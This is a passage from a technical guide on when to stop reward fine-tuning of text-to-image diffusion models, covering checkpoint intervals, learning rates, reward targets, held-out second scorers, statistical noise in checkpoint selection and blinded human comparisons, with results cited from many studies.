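Suppose the stopping window runs from update 6 to update 14, as it might in a fast run with reward backpropagation. Saving every 10 updates leaves one checkpoint in the window, at update 10, while saving every 2 leaves five. Saving every 10 could also miss an equally long window entirely, such as one from update 11 to update 19.

If the program saves every s updates, a window of w updates contains at least w/s checkpoints, rounded down. The window from update 6 to update 14 is nine updates long, so an interval of 3 guarantees three checkpoints and an interval of 10 guarantees none.

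NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion with DRaFT+*, a tutorial for a variant of DRaFT, gives an example command that limits training to 10,000 steps, validates every 20 steps and saves every 200. That produces 50 checkpoints, enough to follow a decline over thousands of updates, but the first is saved at step 200, long after a nine-update window has ended. Validation also runs more often than saving, so if the check at step 300 looks best, the nearest saved weights are from steps 200 and 400.

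Lengthening the interval between checkpoints as the run goes on covers both fast and slow declines. Saving every 2 updates up to 20, every 10 up to 100 and every 100 up to 10,000 produces 117 checkpoints, compared with 5,000 from saving every 2 updates throughout.

### Learning rate and the width of the window

A lower learning rate spreads the window over more updates. If each update moves the weights in proportion to the learning rate, cutting the rate to a quarter turns a window of updates 6–14 into one of updates 24–56. Saving every 10 updates would then put three checkpoints in the window instead of one. Getting equally far would take four times as many updates and generated images, and the best checkpoint may be no better than before.

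Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, lowered the learning rate for most of the methods they compared, checking the images by eye. Their own method, LaSRO, normally includes a penalty that keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. They could not use the corresponding penalty for the fast generator SDXL-Turbo because that model's developers had not released a necessary component. Instead, they cut the learning rate 300-fold, from 0.000003 to 0.00000001, and still raised the two-step ImageReward score from 0.839 to 0.957.

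Slower training may also lead to different images. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes a method that uses a lagging copy of the model. When the copy caught up faster, the reward also rose faster, but the generator ended up producing plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the text-rendering reward but left out the rest of the scene.

A decay schedule starts at the full learning rate and lowers it during the run, so it mainly stretches the later part. With the 10/√step decay of Clark and colleagues' long runs, which begins after 100 updates, a longer run of s updates adds up to about

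20√s − 100

updates at the full rate. A window that would run from update 200 to update 400 at a constant rate therefore runs from about 225 to 625. A window from 6 to 14 doesn't change, because it closes before the decay begins. Decay also slows any real improvement, and a reward curve that flattens because the learning rate has dropped can look like one that has reached its limit.

Decaying the learning rate can also prevent unstable training, in which the proxy reward itself collapses, as it did in Sheng and colleagues' DDPO run. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a language model trained on mathematics problems at a constant learning rate peaked near step 200, and its reward had fallen almost to zero by step 280. A cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, avoided the collapse.

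A cosine schedule ties the learning rate to the planned length of the run, so the step number of a pilot's best checkpoint can't simply be used as the length of a new run. Suppose a 300-step pilot decays to 15% of its highest rate, as in that example, and its best checkpoint is at step 150. Ignoring warm-up, the pilot has by then completed the equivalent of about 127 steps at the highest rate. A new run planned for 150 steps would go through the whole decay and complete the equivalent of only about 86. To reach the pilot's best point again, the developer would need to keep the 300-step schedule and stop at step 150.

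### Stopping at a reward target

A reward target stops faster runs earlier. With a target, the three RAM runs would have stopped at steps 160, 100 and 210, all at about the same reward. Liang and colleagues offer some support for measuring progress by reward. A penalty for departing from the base model slowed their runs, but at comparable rewards the images showed similar hacking with and without the penalty.

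But the developer has to choose the target reward. A GenEval score of 0.95 is fairly easy to interpret, because the program checks whether each image meets the prompt's requirements. A PickScore or HPSv2 value can't be interpreted this way, so the developer needs a pilot run to find the reward at which the images are still good.

Copying a target from another project is risky, even with GenEval. Before any fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.63 in tests by Passaro and colleagues and 0.20 in tests by Liang and colleagues, who had switched off classifier-free guidance. With a target of 0.60, the model would need no training in the first setup, but its score would have to triple in the second.

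Equal reward does not guarantee equal quality either. Passaro and colleagues' RAM runs on text rendering show how far apart two models with the same score can be:

| Weight of the penalty | Average steps to a reward of 0.96 | FID from the base model's images | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model, no training | | | 1.004 |
| 2 | 67 | 219 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 123 | 138 | 1.062 |
| 5 | 137 | 137 | 1.040 |

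All three trained configurations reached the target. The one with the weakest penalty reached it in about half the steps, but its images had moved much further from the base model's and scored far worse on ImageReward, which was not used in training. A developer relying only on the target would have accepted that model. These results also count against Liang and colleagues' observation that runs at similar rewards look similarly hacked.

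A run may never reach its target reward. On GenEval with a penalty weight of 4, all three RAM runs peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then declined, and at least one did not reach 0.95. A reward target therefore also needs a step limit and a rule for which checkpoint to keep if the run falls short.

*EasyTune* (2026), which fine-tunes human motion generators, recommends stopping soon after the reward first converges, at a point chosen by validation performance, rather than at a fixed target. That helps only if the validation measure differs from the training reward. Waiting for convergence can also take far too long. AlignProp's aesthetic score was still rising well after the epoch at which its developers chose to stop.

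### Comparing methods at the same reward

Passaro and colleagues used reward targets to compare training methods, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.96 on GenEval and 0.96 on text rendering. Every 10 training steps they measured the reward on the task's full set of test prompts, 2,212 for GenEval and 1,018 for text rendering. For each run they kept the first checkpoint that reached the threshold.

Passaro and colleagues trained RAM and their own variants of it, which add rewards for variety or for closeness to the base model's images. They used three seeds per configuration and gave each run 288 GPU hours on GenEval or 144 on text rendering. A configuration counted as reaching a threshold only if all three seeds reached it within that budget. If any seed failed, the full tables use the first qualifying checkpoint for the seeds that succeeded and the checkpoint with the highest reward for the others,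 or the earliest such checkpoint if tied. They left those configurations out when deciding which methods had won.

Each of the five older methods had one checkpoint, two from published weights and three from single new runs. The reward of one method, RSM, jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between consecutive checkpoints, so the checkpoint at 0.94 was used. With only one run per older method, it is unknown how much each result depends on the seed.

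To evaluate the chosen checkpoints, they generated 64 images for each of 256 prompts from the task's test set and 256 from DrawBench, a separate collection. Every model started from the same 64 noise seeds. They measured how much the images differed from the base model's and, within each prompt, from each other. They counted two configurations as tied if their averages differed by no more than the larger of their standard deviations across seeds.

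Comparing methods at the same reward matters because they improve at different speeds. After 300 iterations on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in Liang and colleagues' experiment, DDPO had raised the HPSv2.1 score (HPSv2.1 is a later version of HPSv2) from 0.175 to 0.225, while GRPO had raised it to 0.360. DDPO might well have kept more variety because it had changed the model less. If two methods reach the same reward and one keeps more variety, it has done so without a lower score.

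The protocol doesn't identify the best checkpoint for users. In RAM runs with a penalty weight of 1, most of the loss in diversity happened long before any run reached the 0.95 threshold. The diversity score on GenEval prompts fell from 0.302 to 0.179 in the first 30 steps and was 0.163 at the threshold.

Choosing checkpoints on the test prompts also introduces a bias. If a model's true GenEval score stays at 0.945 and each of the 2,212 prompts yields one image that passes or fails, the standard error is about 0.005, and a single check has roughly a 15% chance of scoring 0.95 or more. Over five checks with independent errors, the chance that at least one reaches 0.95 is more than half. The score at the first crossing therefore tends to overstate the true reward, and a run with noisier scores may reach the threshold too early. The effect on Passaro and colleagues' main comparisons is probably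 smaller, because they did not select checkpoints by distance or diversity and also tested on DrawBench. Using one set of prompts to choose the checkpoint and another to report its score would remove the bias from the reported reward.

### Showing several checkpoints

Jia and colleagues avoided depending on one threshold by plotting FID against ImageReward for each method's checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 updates. Readers can compare the methods wherever their curves overlap and see how much each method's FID worsens as ImageReward rises.

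Their main table still reports one checkpoint per method, the one with the lowest FID. With checkpoints chosen this way, LaSRO raised the two-step generator's ImageReward score from 0.781 to 0.998, and the next-best method reached 0.836. They measured FID on the same prompt collection they used for the reported scores, so the choice again depends on test data. They also caution that FID doesn't always agree with human judgement.

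Jia and colleagues saved LaSRO checkpoints 1,000 updates apart, but their learning rate was only 0.000003. Multiplying learning rate by number of updates gives 0.015 for 5,000 LaSRO updates, close to the 0.014 for AlignProp's 14 updates at 0.001. By this measure, LaSRO's spacing is equivalent to saving an AlignProp checkpoint every three updates, though the comparison is loose because the two projects trained different models.

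## Watching a second reward model that training does not use

Developers set a step budget or a reward target by judging image quality before the main run. A held-out reward model gives them a new measurement at every checkpoint. Because training does not use this model, its score may fall when the images get worse, even if the proxy reward keeps rising. Black and colleagues used the LAION predictor this way when they trained DDPO on ImageReward, and saw the LAION score drop on one prompt.

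### The procedure

The developer chooses a list of prompts that training doesn't use and fixes the starting noise for each one. The base model and every saved checkpoint generate images from these prompts and noise. The developer averages the second reward model's scores for each checkpoint, stops the run when the average starts to fall, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest average.

Scoring 20 checkpoints on 500 images each takes 10,000 images, more than the 8,000 that Clark and colleagues used to train each of their short DRaFT runs. Evaluation images take less compute than training images because they need no gradients, but with a fast training method, evaluation can still take as long as training. It is often easier to finish a short run and then score the saved checkpoints, starting with every fourth one and then scoring those near the best.

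Plotting the second score against the proxy reward, as well as against the step number, lets the developer compare on one graph two runs that improve at different speeds. It also shows how much the second score rises or falls for each additional point of proxy reward.

### What happens to the second score

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, not the Pinterest team) drew such graphs for three pairs of scorers in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They trained on the LAION predictor and checked with ImageReward, trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore, and then swapped that second pair. They treated a second score that fell, or rose only slowly, as a sign of overoptimization. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, comparing DDPO and AlignProp with their own policy-gradient method, TDPO, which estimates a reward for every denoising step instead of scoring only the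 finished image.

In all three pairings, DDPO and AlignProp did worse on the second scorer than TDPO. The team also ran DDPO with 100 updates instead of 2 per round of 256 images. DDPO then needed fewer images to raise the proxy reward, but it did worse on the second scorer. Someone who looked only at the proxy reward would have counted the change as an improvement.

The images differed in a similar way. At a LAION score of about 7, AlignProp's animals all had the same painted style, while DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". But Zhang and colleagues used the second scores to compare training methods, including their own, and not to choose checkpoints, so their results don't show whether the second score peaks when the images are best.

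Clark and colleagues measured how much a gain on one scorer carries over to another. The last column of this table gives each model's HPSv2 gain as a share of the largest gain.

| DRaFT-LV model | Average HPSv2 score | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| base model, no fine-tuning | 0.2695 | 0% |
| trained on PickScore | 0.2870 | 21% |
| trained on HPSv2, with Pick-a-Pic prompts | 0.3349 | 78% |
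| trained on HPSv2, with HPSv2's own prompts | 0.3536 | 100% |

The gain shrank by about a fifth when the prompts changed and by about four-fifths when the reward model changed. Some of the second loss may be harmless, because PickScore and HPSv2 were not designed to measure exactly the same thing, but some of it probably comes from training exploiting errors in HPSv2. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the best generator in the same comparison without reward fine-tuning, scored only 0.2786, so training on HPSv2 took an old model far beyond the range of ordinary generators.

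The model trained on PickScore also beat every one of those generators on HPSv2. That alone does not show that the model is in the stopping window, because a second score can pass its peak and still be higher than the base model's. To check, the developer needs the second score's whole curve over training.

Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) recorded such curves in *VARD*. They trained on the LAION predictor, PickScore or ImageReward, saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, and scored the images with HPSv2. Methods without a penalty for moving away from the base model, including ReFL and a version of DRaFT that trained all the weights, often ended with much lower HPSv2 scores. The drop was largest for the LAION predictor. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the short list of 45 animals and to the predictor not taking the prompt into account. The same combination led to early trouble in other projects.

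Tracking several scores gives more information than tracking one. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GRPO without a penalty, once on text rendering and once on GenEval. They then measured five scores that neither run had used. CLIPScore is the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the prompt. HPSv3 is a successor to HPSv2 built on a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input.

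| Measure | Base model | Trained on text rendering, 600 steps | Trained on GenEval, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LAION | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.6 |

Nearly every held-out score fell, so a second scorer can catch this kind of damage. The exception was CLIPScore, which rose slightly after training on GenEval while HPSv3 fell by almost a third. GenEval rewards images that contain the right objects, and CLIPScore roughly does too. Which model looks worse also depends on the scorer. The text-rendering model scored lower on LAION, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore, but the GenEval model scored lower on HPSv3.

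The last row measures variety. For each prompt, He and colleagues generated several images and averaged the distance between their features, as computed by the vision model DINOv3. An average of single-image scores cannot detect a loss of variety. If a generator drew the same excellent picture every time, its average reward would stay high while this distance fell to zero, so a developer who cares about variety has to measure it separately.

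### Different scorers, different stopping points

*HPSv3++* (2026) introduces a new reward model and compares it with HPSv3 by fine-tuning several generators on each. Its results allow a direct test of the stopping rule. The scores below are for FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv3, with 500 prompts at each checkpoint. The highest value in each column is in bold.

| Step | HPSv2 | LAION | CLIPScore | GenEval |
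|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2769 | 6.00 | 0.2705 | 0.870 |
| 100 | 0.2908 | 6.10 | **0.2727** | 0.878 |
| 200 | 0.3022 | 6.16 | 0.2708 | **0.893** |
| 300 | 0.3135 | 6.24 | 0.2706 | 0.880 |
| 400 | 0.3237 | 6.32 | 0.2690 | 0.870 |
| 500 | **0.3293** | **6.51** | 0.2629 | 0.825 |

With CLIPScore as the second scorer, a developer would keep step 100, and with GenEval, step 200. With HPSv2 or the LAION predictor, the developer would continue training past step 500, and by then the model placed objects less accurately than before fine-tuning. HPSv2 is a particularly poor check here because HPSv3, its successor, was designed to predict the same kind of preference.

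The scorers agree more closely in another run, which fine-tuned Qwen-Image with HPSv3++ as the reward. HPSv2, LAION and GenEval all peaked at step 300, and only CLIPScore peaked earlier, at step 100. Because such different measures agree, step 300 is a much safer choice than any checkpoint in the FLUX run.

### Testing scorers on damaged images

A rising second score is reassuring only if the scorer gives damaged images lower scores. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) examined this directly. The generator was Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that produces an image piece by piece, as a language model produces words. The damage may therefore look different in a diffusion model, but diffusion researchers use the same scorers.

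They trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps under four reward settings:

- HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, a detector that finds the objects named in a text
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and the detector together

They tracked eight scores during training. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the LAION score, while the detector and ORM scores fell. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the score used for training but lowered HPSv2, LAION and DeQA, which rates image quality. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore (another measure of prompt match) and UnifiedReward (a general-purpose scorer) did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. The plots for the HPSv2 run end at step 1,200 because the scores began to collapse soon after.

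So the detector would have given a warning in the HPSv2 run, but the LAION predictor would not have. In a larger version of Janus-Pro, training on the detector also raised the ORM score, so ORM would have been a poor check there. A flat score such as PickScore's has no clear peak, so a rule that waits for a downturn will respond mainly to noise.

Under all four rewards, the models produced structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether scorers penalize such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images with the same prompt, in which people had judged one image clean and the other damaged. In the table, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

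| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Damaged image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| LAION | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

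A scorer that guessed at random would average 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 202) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. HPSv2 is one standard error above 50% and DeQA less than half of one, so neither did detectably better than a coin toss. The LAION predictor is 2.4 standard errors below 50%, and MANIQA, which rates technical image quality, is three below. These two gave the damaged image the higher score more often than chance would explain, though the LAION result is less striking as one of nine. Damaged images may tend to be sharper or more colourful, which would raise such scores.

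Structural damage usually doesn't change Grounding DINO's score, but when the scores do differ, they are informative. The clean and damaged images tied in 143 pairs. In the other 59, the clean image scored higher 78% of the time, which is 4.3 standard errors better than guessing.

ArtifactReward, the best scorer in the table, is the team's own. It asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and computes

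score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

from the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. An automatic search improved the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues don't state whether the 202 test pairs were separate from those images. If the two sets overlapped, 80% is too high an estimate for new images.

### From pairs to checkpoint averages

An accuracy of 68% sounds low, but a developer compares averages over hundreds of images, where small differences add up. Suppose scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and damage shifts the score down without changing the spread. A scorer that is right on a fraction p of pairs then lowers its score for a damaged image by

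√2 · Φ⁻¹(p) · σ,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For ImageReward, that comes to about 0.65σ. If 20% more of the images are damaged at the later of two checkpoints, the average falls by about 0.13σ. With n separate images per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n), so the drop reaches two standard errors at about 500 images.

The same calculation gives about 140 images for ArtifactReward and more than 10,000 for HPSv2. More images would not help the LAION predictor, because its average would tend to rise as the damage spread.

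The calculation assumes that nothing else about the images changes. In practice, training also makes them more colourful or detailed, which can raise the score by more than the damage lowers it, so a scorer that passes the pair test can still fail to show when the images start getting worse.

### Why scorers share errors

A second scorer is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the training reward. A simple model shows how much shared error matters. Let t be the progress of training, and suppose that the proxy reward rises steadily as t while the true gain in quality is t − t²/2. Quality peaks at t = 1 and is back at the base model's level at t = 2. The difference between the two, t²/2, is the error that training has exploited. If the second scorer shares a fraction c of that error, its score is

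t − t²/2 + c·t²/2 = t − (1 − c)·t²/2,

which peaks at t = 1/(1 − c).

With c = 0.2, the second score peaks at t = 1.25, when 94% of the best gain remains. With c = 0.5, it peaks at t = 2, when none of the gain remains. With c = 1, it never turns down. Real curves will have other shapes, but in general, the more error the two scorers share, the later the second score turns down.

Two reward models can share errors because they have the same backbone, as HPSv2 and PickScore do with CLIP. If CLIP gives a normal hand and a six-fingered hand almost the same embedding, both scorers start with that weakness, and their own fine-tuning may not correct it. The DRaFT comparison above and two of the three pairings in the TDPO tests used these two scorers to check each other, so they probably make overoptimization look milder than it was. The pairing of the LAION predictor with ImageReward is more independent,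 because ImageReward is built on BLIP rather than CLIP.

Training data is another cause. People comparing images from ordinary generators may favour rich colour and fine detail, and any scorer trained on their choices will learn to give such images higher scores. This could explain why the LAION score rose when Hong and colleagues trained on HPSv2, even though the two scorers use different versions of CLIP.

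Errors may also grow during the run, as the generator moves away from the scorer's training images. As evidence, *HPSv3++* reports that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores among images for the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during fine-tuning. The paper interprets this as a loss of ability to tell good images from bad ones. However, the images had also become more alike, which alone would make their scores more similar.

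HPSv3++ is an attempt to fix this. Its training data includes images from reward fine-tuning runs, and it takes the stage of the run as an extra input. The standard deviation of its scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67 as fine-tuning went on, partly because its training objective encouraged a wider spread for later stages.

Changing only the stage input of HPSv3++ from its lowest to its highest value raised the standard deviation of its scores for the same Stable Diffusion 1.5 images from 0.72 to 1.05. Anyone who uses HPSv3++ to compare checkpoints should therefore give it the same stage value for all of them, because otherwise the score could change even if the images did not.

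Twelve annotators compared images from two versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts, and chose the version trained on HPSv3++ over the one trained on HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons. This supports using HPSv3++ as a training reward, but it doesn't test how well HPSv3++ works for choosing a checkpoint.

### Choosing and testing the second scorer

The second scorer should differ from the training reward in both its backbone and its purpose. For a run trained on HPSv2 or PickScore, an object detector or a question about artifacts is a better check than the other preference scorer. For a run trained on GenEval, a human-preference scorer is more informative than CLIPScore. Newer scorers should be paired with care because many use vision-language models from the same family and may share weaknesses. For example, HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL and ArtifactReward on Qwen2.5-VL.

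A general-purpose vision-language model can also act as the second scorer, but it helps to ask it about each aspect of quality separately. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate images from the larger Janus-Pro before and after training on HPSv2. The aesthetic rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653, while realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475. A single question about overall quality could have hidden the drop in realism.

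Such judges can be wrong too. For the smaller Janus-Pro, GPT-4o's realism rating rose from 0.355 to 0.452 after the same training, which suggests a clear improvement. But the faithfulness score on EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a different vision-language model, fell slightly, from 0.764 to 0.757.

The developer can test candidate scorers on images from the run or from a pilot. One way is to generate images from an early checkpoint and a visibly damaged late one, using the same prompts and noise, and mark the pairs in which one image is clearly worse. Each candidate then scores the images in those pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a scorer needs to prefer the better image in about 60% of pairs to be distinguishable from guessing. The test can rule out a scorer that scores the damaged images higher. Passing is weaker evidence that a scorer will detect damage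 early, because the first signs are subtler.

Using several scorers reduces the chance that all of them share the reward's weakness. If they measure different things, such as prompt match, realism and variety, the developer can stop when any one of them clearly falls. Averaging them would allow a large gain in colour to cancel a loss of realism. However, stopping on any one scorer causes more false alarms. If each of four scorers has a 5% chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 19%. That may be acceptable, since stopping somewhat early usually does less harm than stopping late.

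Adding the second scorer to the training reward stops it from being an independent check. Training then optimizes its score too, and that score can rise because of the scorer's own errors. The same applies, to a lesser degree, when a scorer only decides which images receive a penalty. The method of He and colleagues uses the LAION predictor and ImageReward in this way, so neither is fully held out for models trained with that method.

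### Noise and the luckiest checkpoint

An average over a few hundred images has a random error, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest average favours those whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and the developer scores each on its own random set of images. The highest of 20 independent normal errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the winner's score will be too high by about that much. The expected overestimate is 1.2 standard errors for 5 checkpoints and 2.5 for 100. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each average covers 400 images, the standard error is 0.05, and the best of 20 will score about 0.09 too high on average.

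If each of the 500 prompts yielded one image that passed or failed, each score in the GenEval column for FLUX has a standard error of about 0.015. The drop from 0.893 at step 200 to 0.825 at step 500 is then about three standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real. The drop from step 200 to step 300 is less than one standard error, and the base model's 0.870 is about one standard error below the peak. These scores support stopping before step 500 but do not show that step 200 was the best choice.

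Using the same prompts and starting noise for every checkpoint makes comparisons more precise. Some prompts score high with any version of the model, and that effect cancels when the developer subtracts one checkpoint's scores from another's. The standard error of the difference is

σ · √(2(1 − ρ)/n),

where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores, n the number of images per checkpoint and ρ the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores for the same prompt and noise. With ρ = 0.8, the error is 45% of what it would be with separate images, which is as good as having five times as many. The lucky gain of the best of 20 shrinks in the same proportion, from 1.9 standard errors to about 0.8. The correlation is likely to weaken as training changes the images more, so neighbouring checkpoints benefit most.

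The developer can also reduce noise by averaging each checkpoint's score with those of its two neighbours, then looking for the peak of the smoothed curve. If the errors are independent, this divides the standard error by about 1.7. But if only two or three checkpoints fall within the stopping window, the average will mix them with worse ones and flatten the peak. Generating more images at those checkpoints is then a better use of the computing time.

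Under a patience rule, the developer stops the run once the second score has failed to reach a new high for several checks in a row. Suppose quality is still rising by one standard error per check and the errors are independent. The next score will still be lower than the current one about 24% of the time, so stopping at the first drop would soon end a run that was still improving. The next three scores will all be lower than the current one less than 1% of the time. Waiting for three checks takes some extra training but does not harm the result, because the earlier checkpoints are still on disk.

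None of these steps makes the winning score an unbiased estimate. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts and new noise removes the part of its lead that came from lucky images. The developer should not use that new score to make any further choice. The second scorer's errors may also have favoured the chosen checkpoint, and new images do not remove them. For the final report, the developer therefore needs a third scorer that influenced neither the training nor the choice, preferably one with a different backbone from the other two.

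## Looking at the images and asking people to compare them

For each training method, Black and colleagues picked by hand the last checkpoint before the model began to deteriorate and took their sample images from it. They did this because they knew of no general method for preventing overoptimization. Inspecting images requires no second scorer, and a person can notice faults that nobody thought to measure.

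Their rule selects a checkpoint at the late end of the stopping window. Early damage is easy to overlook, so that checkpoint may already be past the best one. A somewhat earlier checkpoint is safer, since stopping late usually does more harm than stopping early.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed TDPO, object that early stopping in DDPO and AlignProp relies on interactive inspection, which doesn't scale. With 20 prompts and 8 images per prompt, a reviewer has to look at 160 images per checkpoint. A run with 117 checkpoints would produce 18,720 images, which would take 26 hours to review at five seconds each.

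Inspection can also introduce bias. Researchers who know which method made the images may unintentionally pick a flattering checkpoint for their own method and a poor one for a rival. In Black and colleagues' work, this bias could have affected the sample images but not the main comparison of methods, which used reward curves.

### What to look for

The kind of damage depends on the reward. This table lists reported faults and what a reviewer needs to see to recognize each one.

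| Fault | Reward | Reported by | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image for every prompt | not stated | Prabhudesai and colleagues | several prompts |
| Near-identical pictures | LAION | Clark and colleagues | several prompts and seeds |
| Same style, background and sunlight | LAION | Zhang and colleagues | several prompts |
| Cartoons replace photographs | match with LLaVA's caption | Black and colleagues | many images |
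| Stronger colours, less realism | HPSv2 | Clark and colleagues | one image beside the base model's |
| High-frequency noise | incompressibility | Black and colleagues | one image |
| Written numbers instead of the right count ("sixx ttutttas") | match with LLaVA's caption | Black and colleagues | one image, if the prompt gives a number |
| Rich detail instead of a simple drawing | PickScore, HPSv2 and LAION combined | Clark and colleagues | one image, if the prompt asks for a simple drawing |
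| Octopus with more than eight arms | incompressibility | Clark and colleagues | one image |
| Duplicated limbs | HPSv2, an object detector and others | Hong and colleagues | one image |

A reviewer needs to see many images to notice a change in style. When Black and colleagues fine-tuned a model on prompts describing animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, nearly all the images became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward wasn't designed to encourage this. They suggest that most pictures of such scenes in the pretraining data were cartoons, or that LLaVA recognizes cartoons more easily. A single cartoon of a dolphin on a bicycle may be a perfectly good image, so it wouldn't show the reviewer that the model had stopped producing photographs.

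Extra limbs are visible in a single image, but ordinary generators produce them too. To tell whether they have become more common, the reviewer also has to count them in images from the base model. If a fault occurs in 10% of images, someone who looks at 8 images has a 57% chance of seeing it at least once, and needs to look at 29 for a 95% chance.

### Choosing the images and hiding the labels

As with a second scorer, the developer should fix a panel of prompts and noise seeds before the run starts. Zhang and colleagues compared methods this way, using seed 42 throughout and models whose images had similar LAION scores. This was enough to reveal that images looked alike across prompts, but one seed per prompt could not show whether a model had begun to produce similar images for the same prompt. A grid of images from eight seeds per prompt would show this.

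Most of the panel's prompts should come from outside the training set. Clark and colleagues trained on 45 animal names and found that the new style carried over to other subjects, so damage can spread too. Training prompts also may not expose a fault. A list of animal names, for example, includes no request for a simple drawing or a given number of objects. The panel should include such requests, chosen to target the reward's likely weaknesses.

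The result of a human comparison can depend on the mix of prompts. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fine-tuned on GenEval with the original model. The fine-tuned model made one image per prompt, while the original made 16, from which a vision-language model picked one (best-of-16). People then judged whether each image matched its prompt. On the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, the fine-tuned model was ahead by 36.7 percentage points. On the other 319 it was 2.2 points behind, a difference small enough to be chance. A comparison without position prompts would have missed the main benefit of training.

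Bhatnagar's study is also a good example of blinding. None of the three labellers was an author or knew the hypotheses. Each worked alone, without knowing which model had made an image, and in most of the study the images came in random order. In the first round, both images for a prompt went to the same labeller, so a strict or generous labeller affected both models equally. A developer can blind a comparison of checkpoints with a script that shuffles the images and replaces their file names with random codes. People may still recognize a late checkpoint by its strong colours, which is a reason to recruit reviewers from outside the project.

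Reviewers also need a written criterion before they see any images. Bhatnagar counted the prompts that only the fine-tuned model could solve and those that only the original model could solve. A second labeller disagreed with the first on 5 of 55 prompts because they interpreted a colour or a count differently. After the labellers agreed on written rules, the fine-tuned model's total stayed at 20, but the original model's rose from 3 to 5.

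"Better" is much harder to define than "matches the prompt". In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) split quality into prompt relevance, aesthetic quality, coherence and artifacts, and had three people rate every image on each. With separate ratings, a developer can see that a checkpoint has become prettier but less faithful to the prompt. The developer still has to decide, preferably in advance, how much of one to give up for the other.

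### How many comparisons are enough

In a paired comparison, a person sees one image from each of two checkpoints, made from the same prompt, and chooses the better one. If the checkpoints are equally good, each should win about half the time. Suppose people in fact prefer one of them with probability p. To detect this with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success, the developer needs about

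n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

independent judgements.

| True preference for the better checkpoint | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 55% | 780 |

Detecting a preference half as far above 50% takes about four times as many judgements. Neighbouring checkpoints are often nearly equal, so telling them apart takes many judgements, while comparing more widely spaced checkpoints takes fewer. If each of four successive checkpoints wins 55% of comparisons with the one before it, and preferences follow the formula used to train the reward models, the last would beat the starting checkpoint about 69% of the time. Around 50 judgements would be enough to detect that preference.

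Judgements that don't separate the checkpoints add little. In Bhatnagar's first round, people gave the same verdict on both images for 302 of the 398 prompts. The other 96 decided the result. The fine-tuned model won 59 of them, which put it 5.5 points ahead overall, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 10.3. The original plan was to collect human judgements on only 80 prompts. On those, the fine-tuned model led by 1.3 points, with an interval from -6.3 to 8.8, so 80 prompts would not have been enough to detect the difference.

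Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a larger paired study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using models trained on HPSv2. They asked workers "Which image is more consistent with the text?" and "Which image quality appears better?" and collected 500 responses per task.

| AlignProp compared with | Preferred for image quality | Preferred for match with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 79.2% | 65.6% |
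| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

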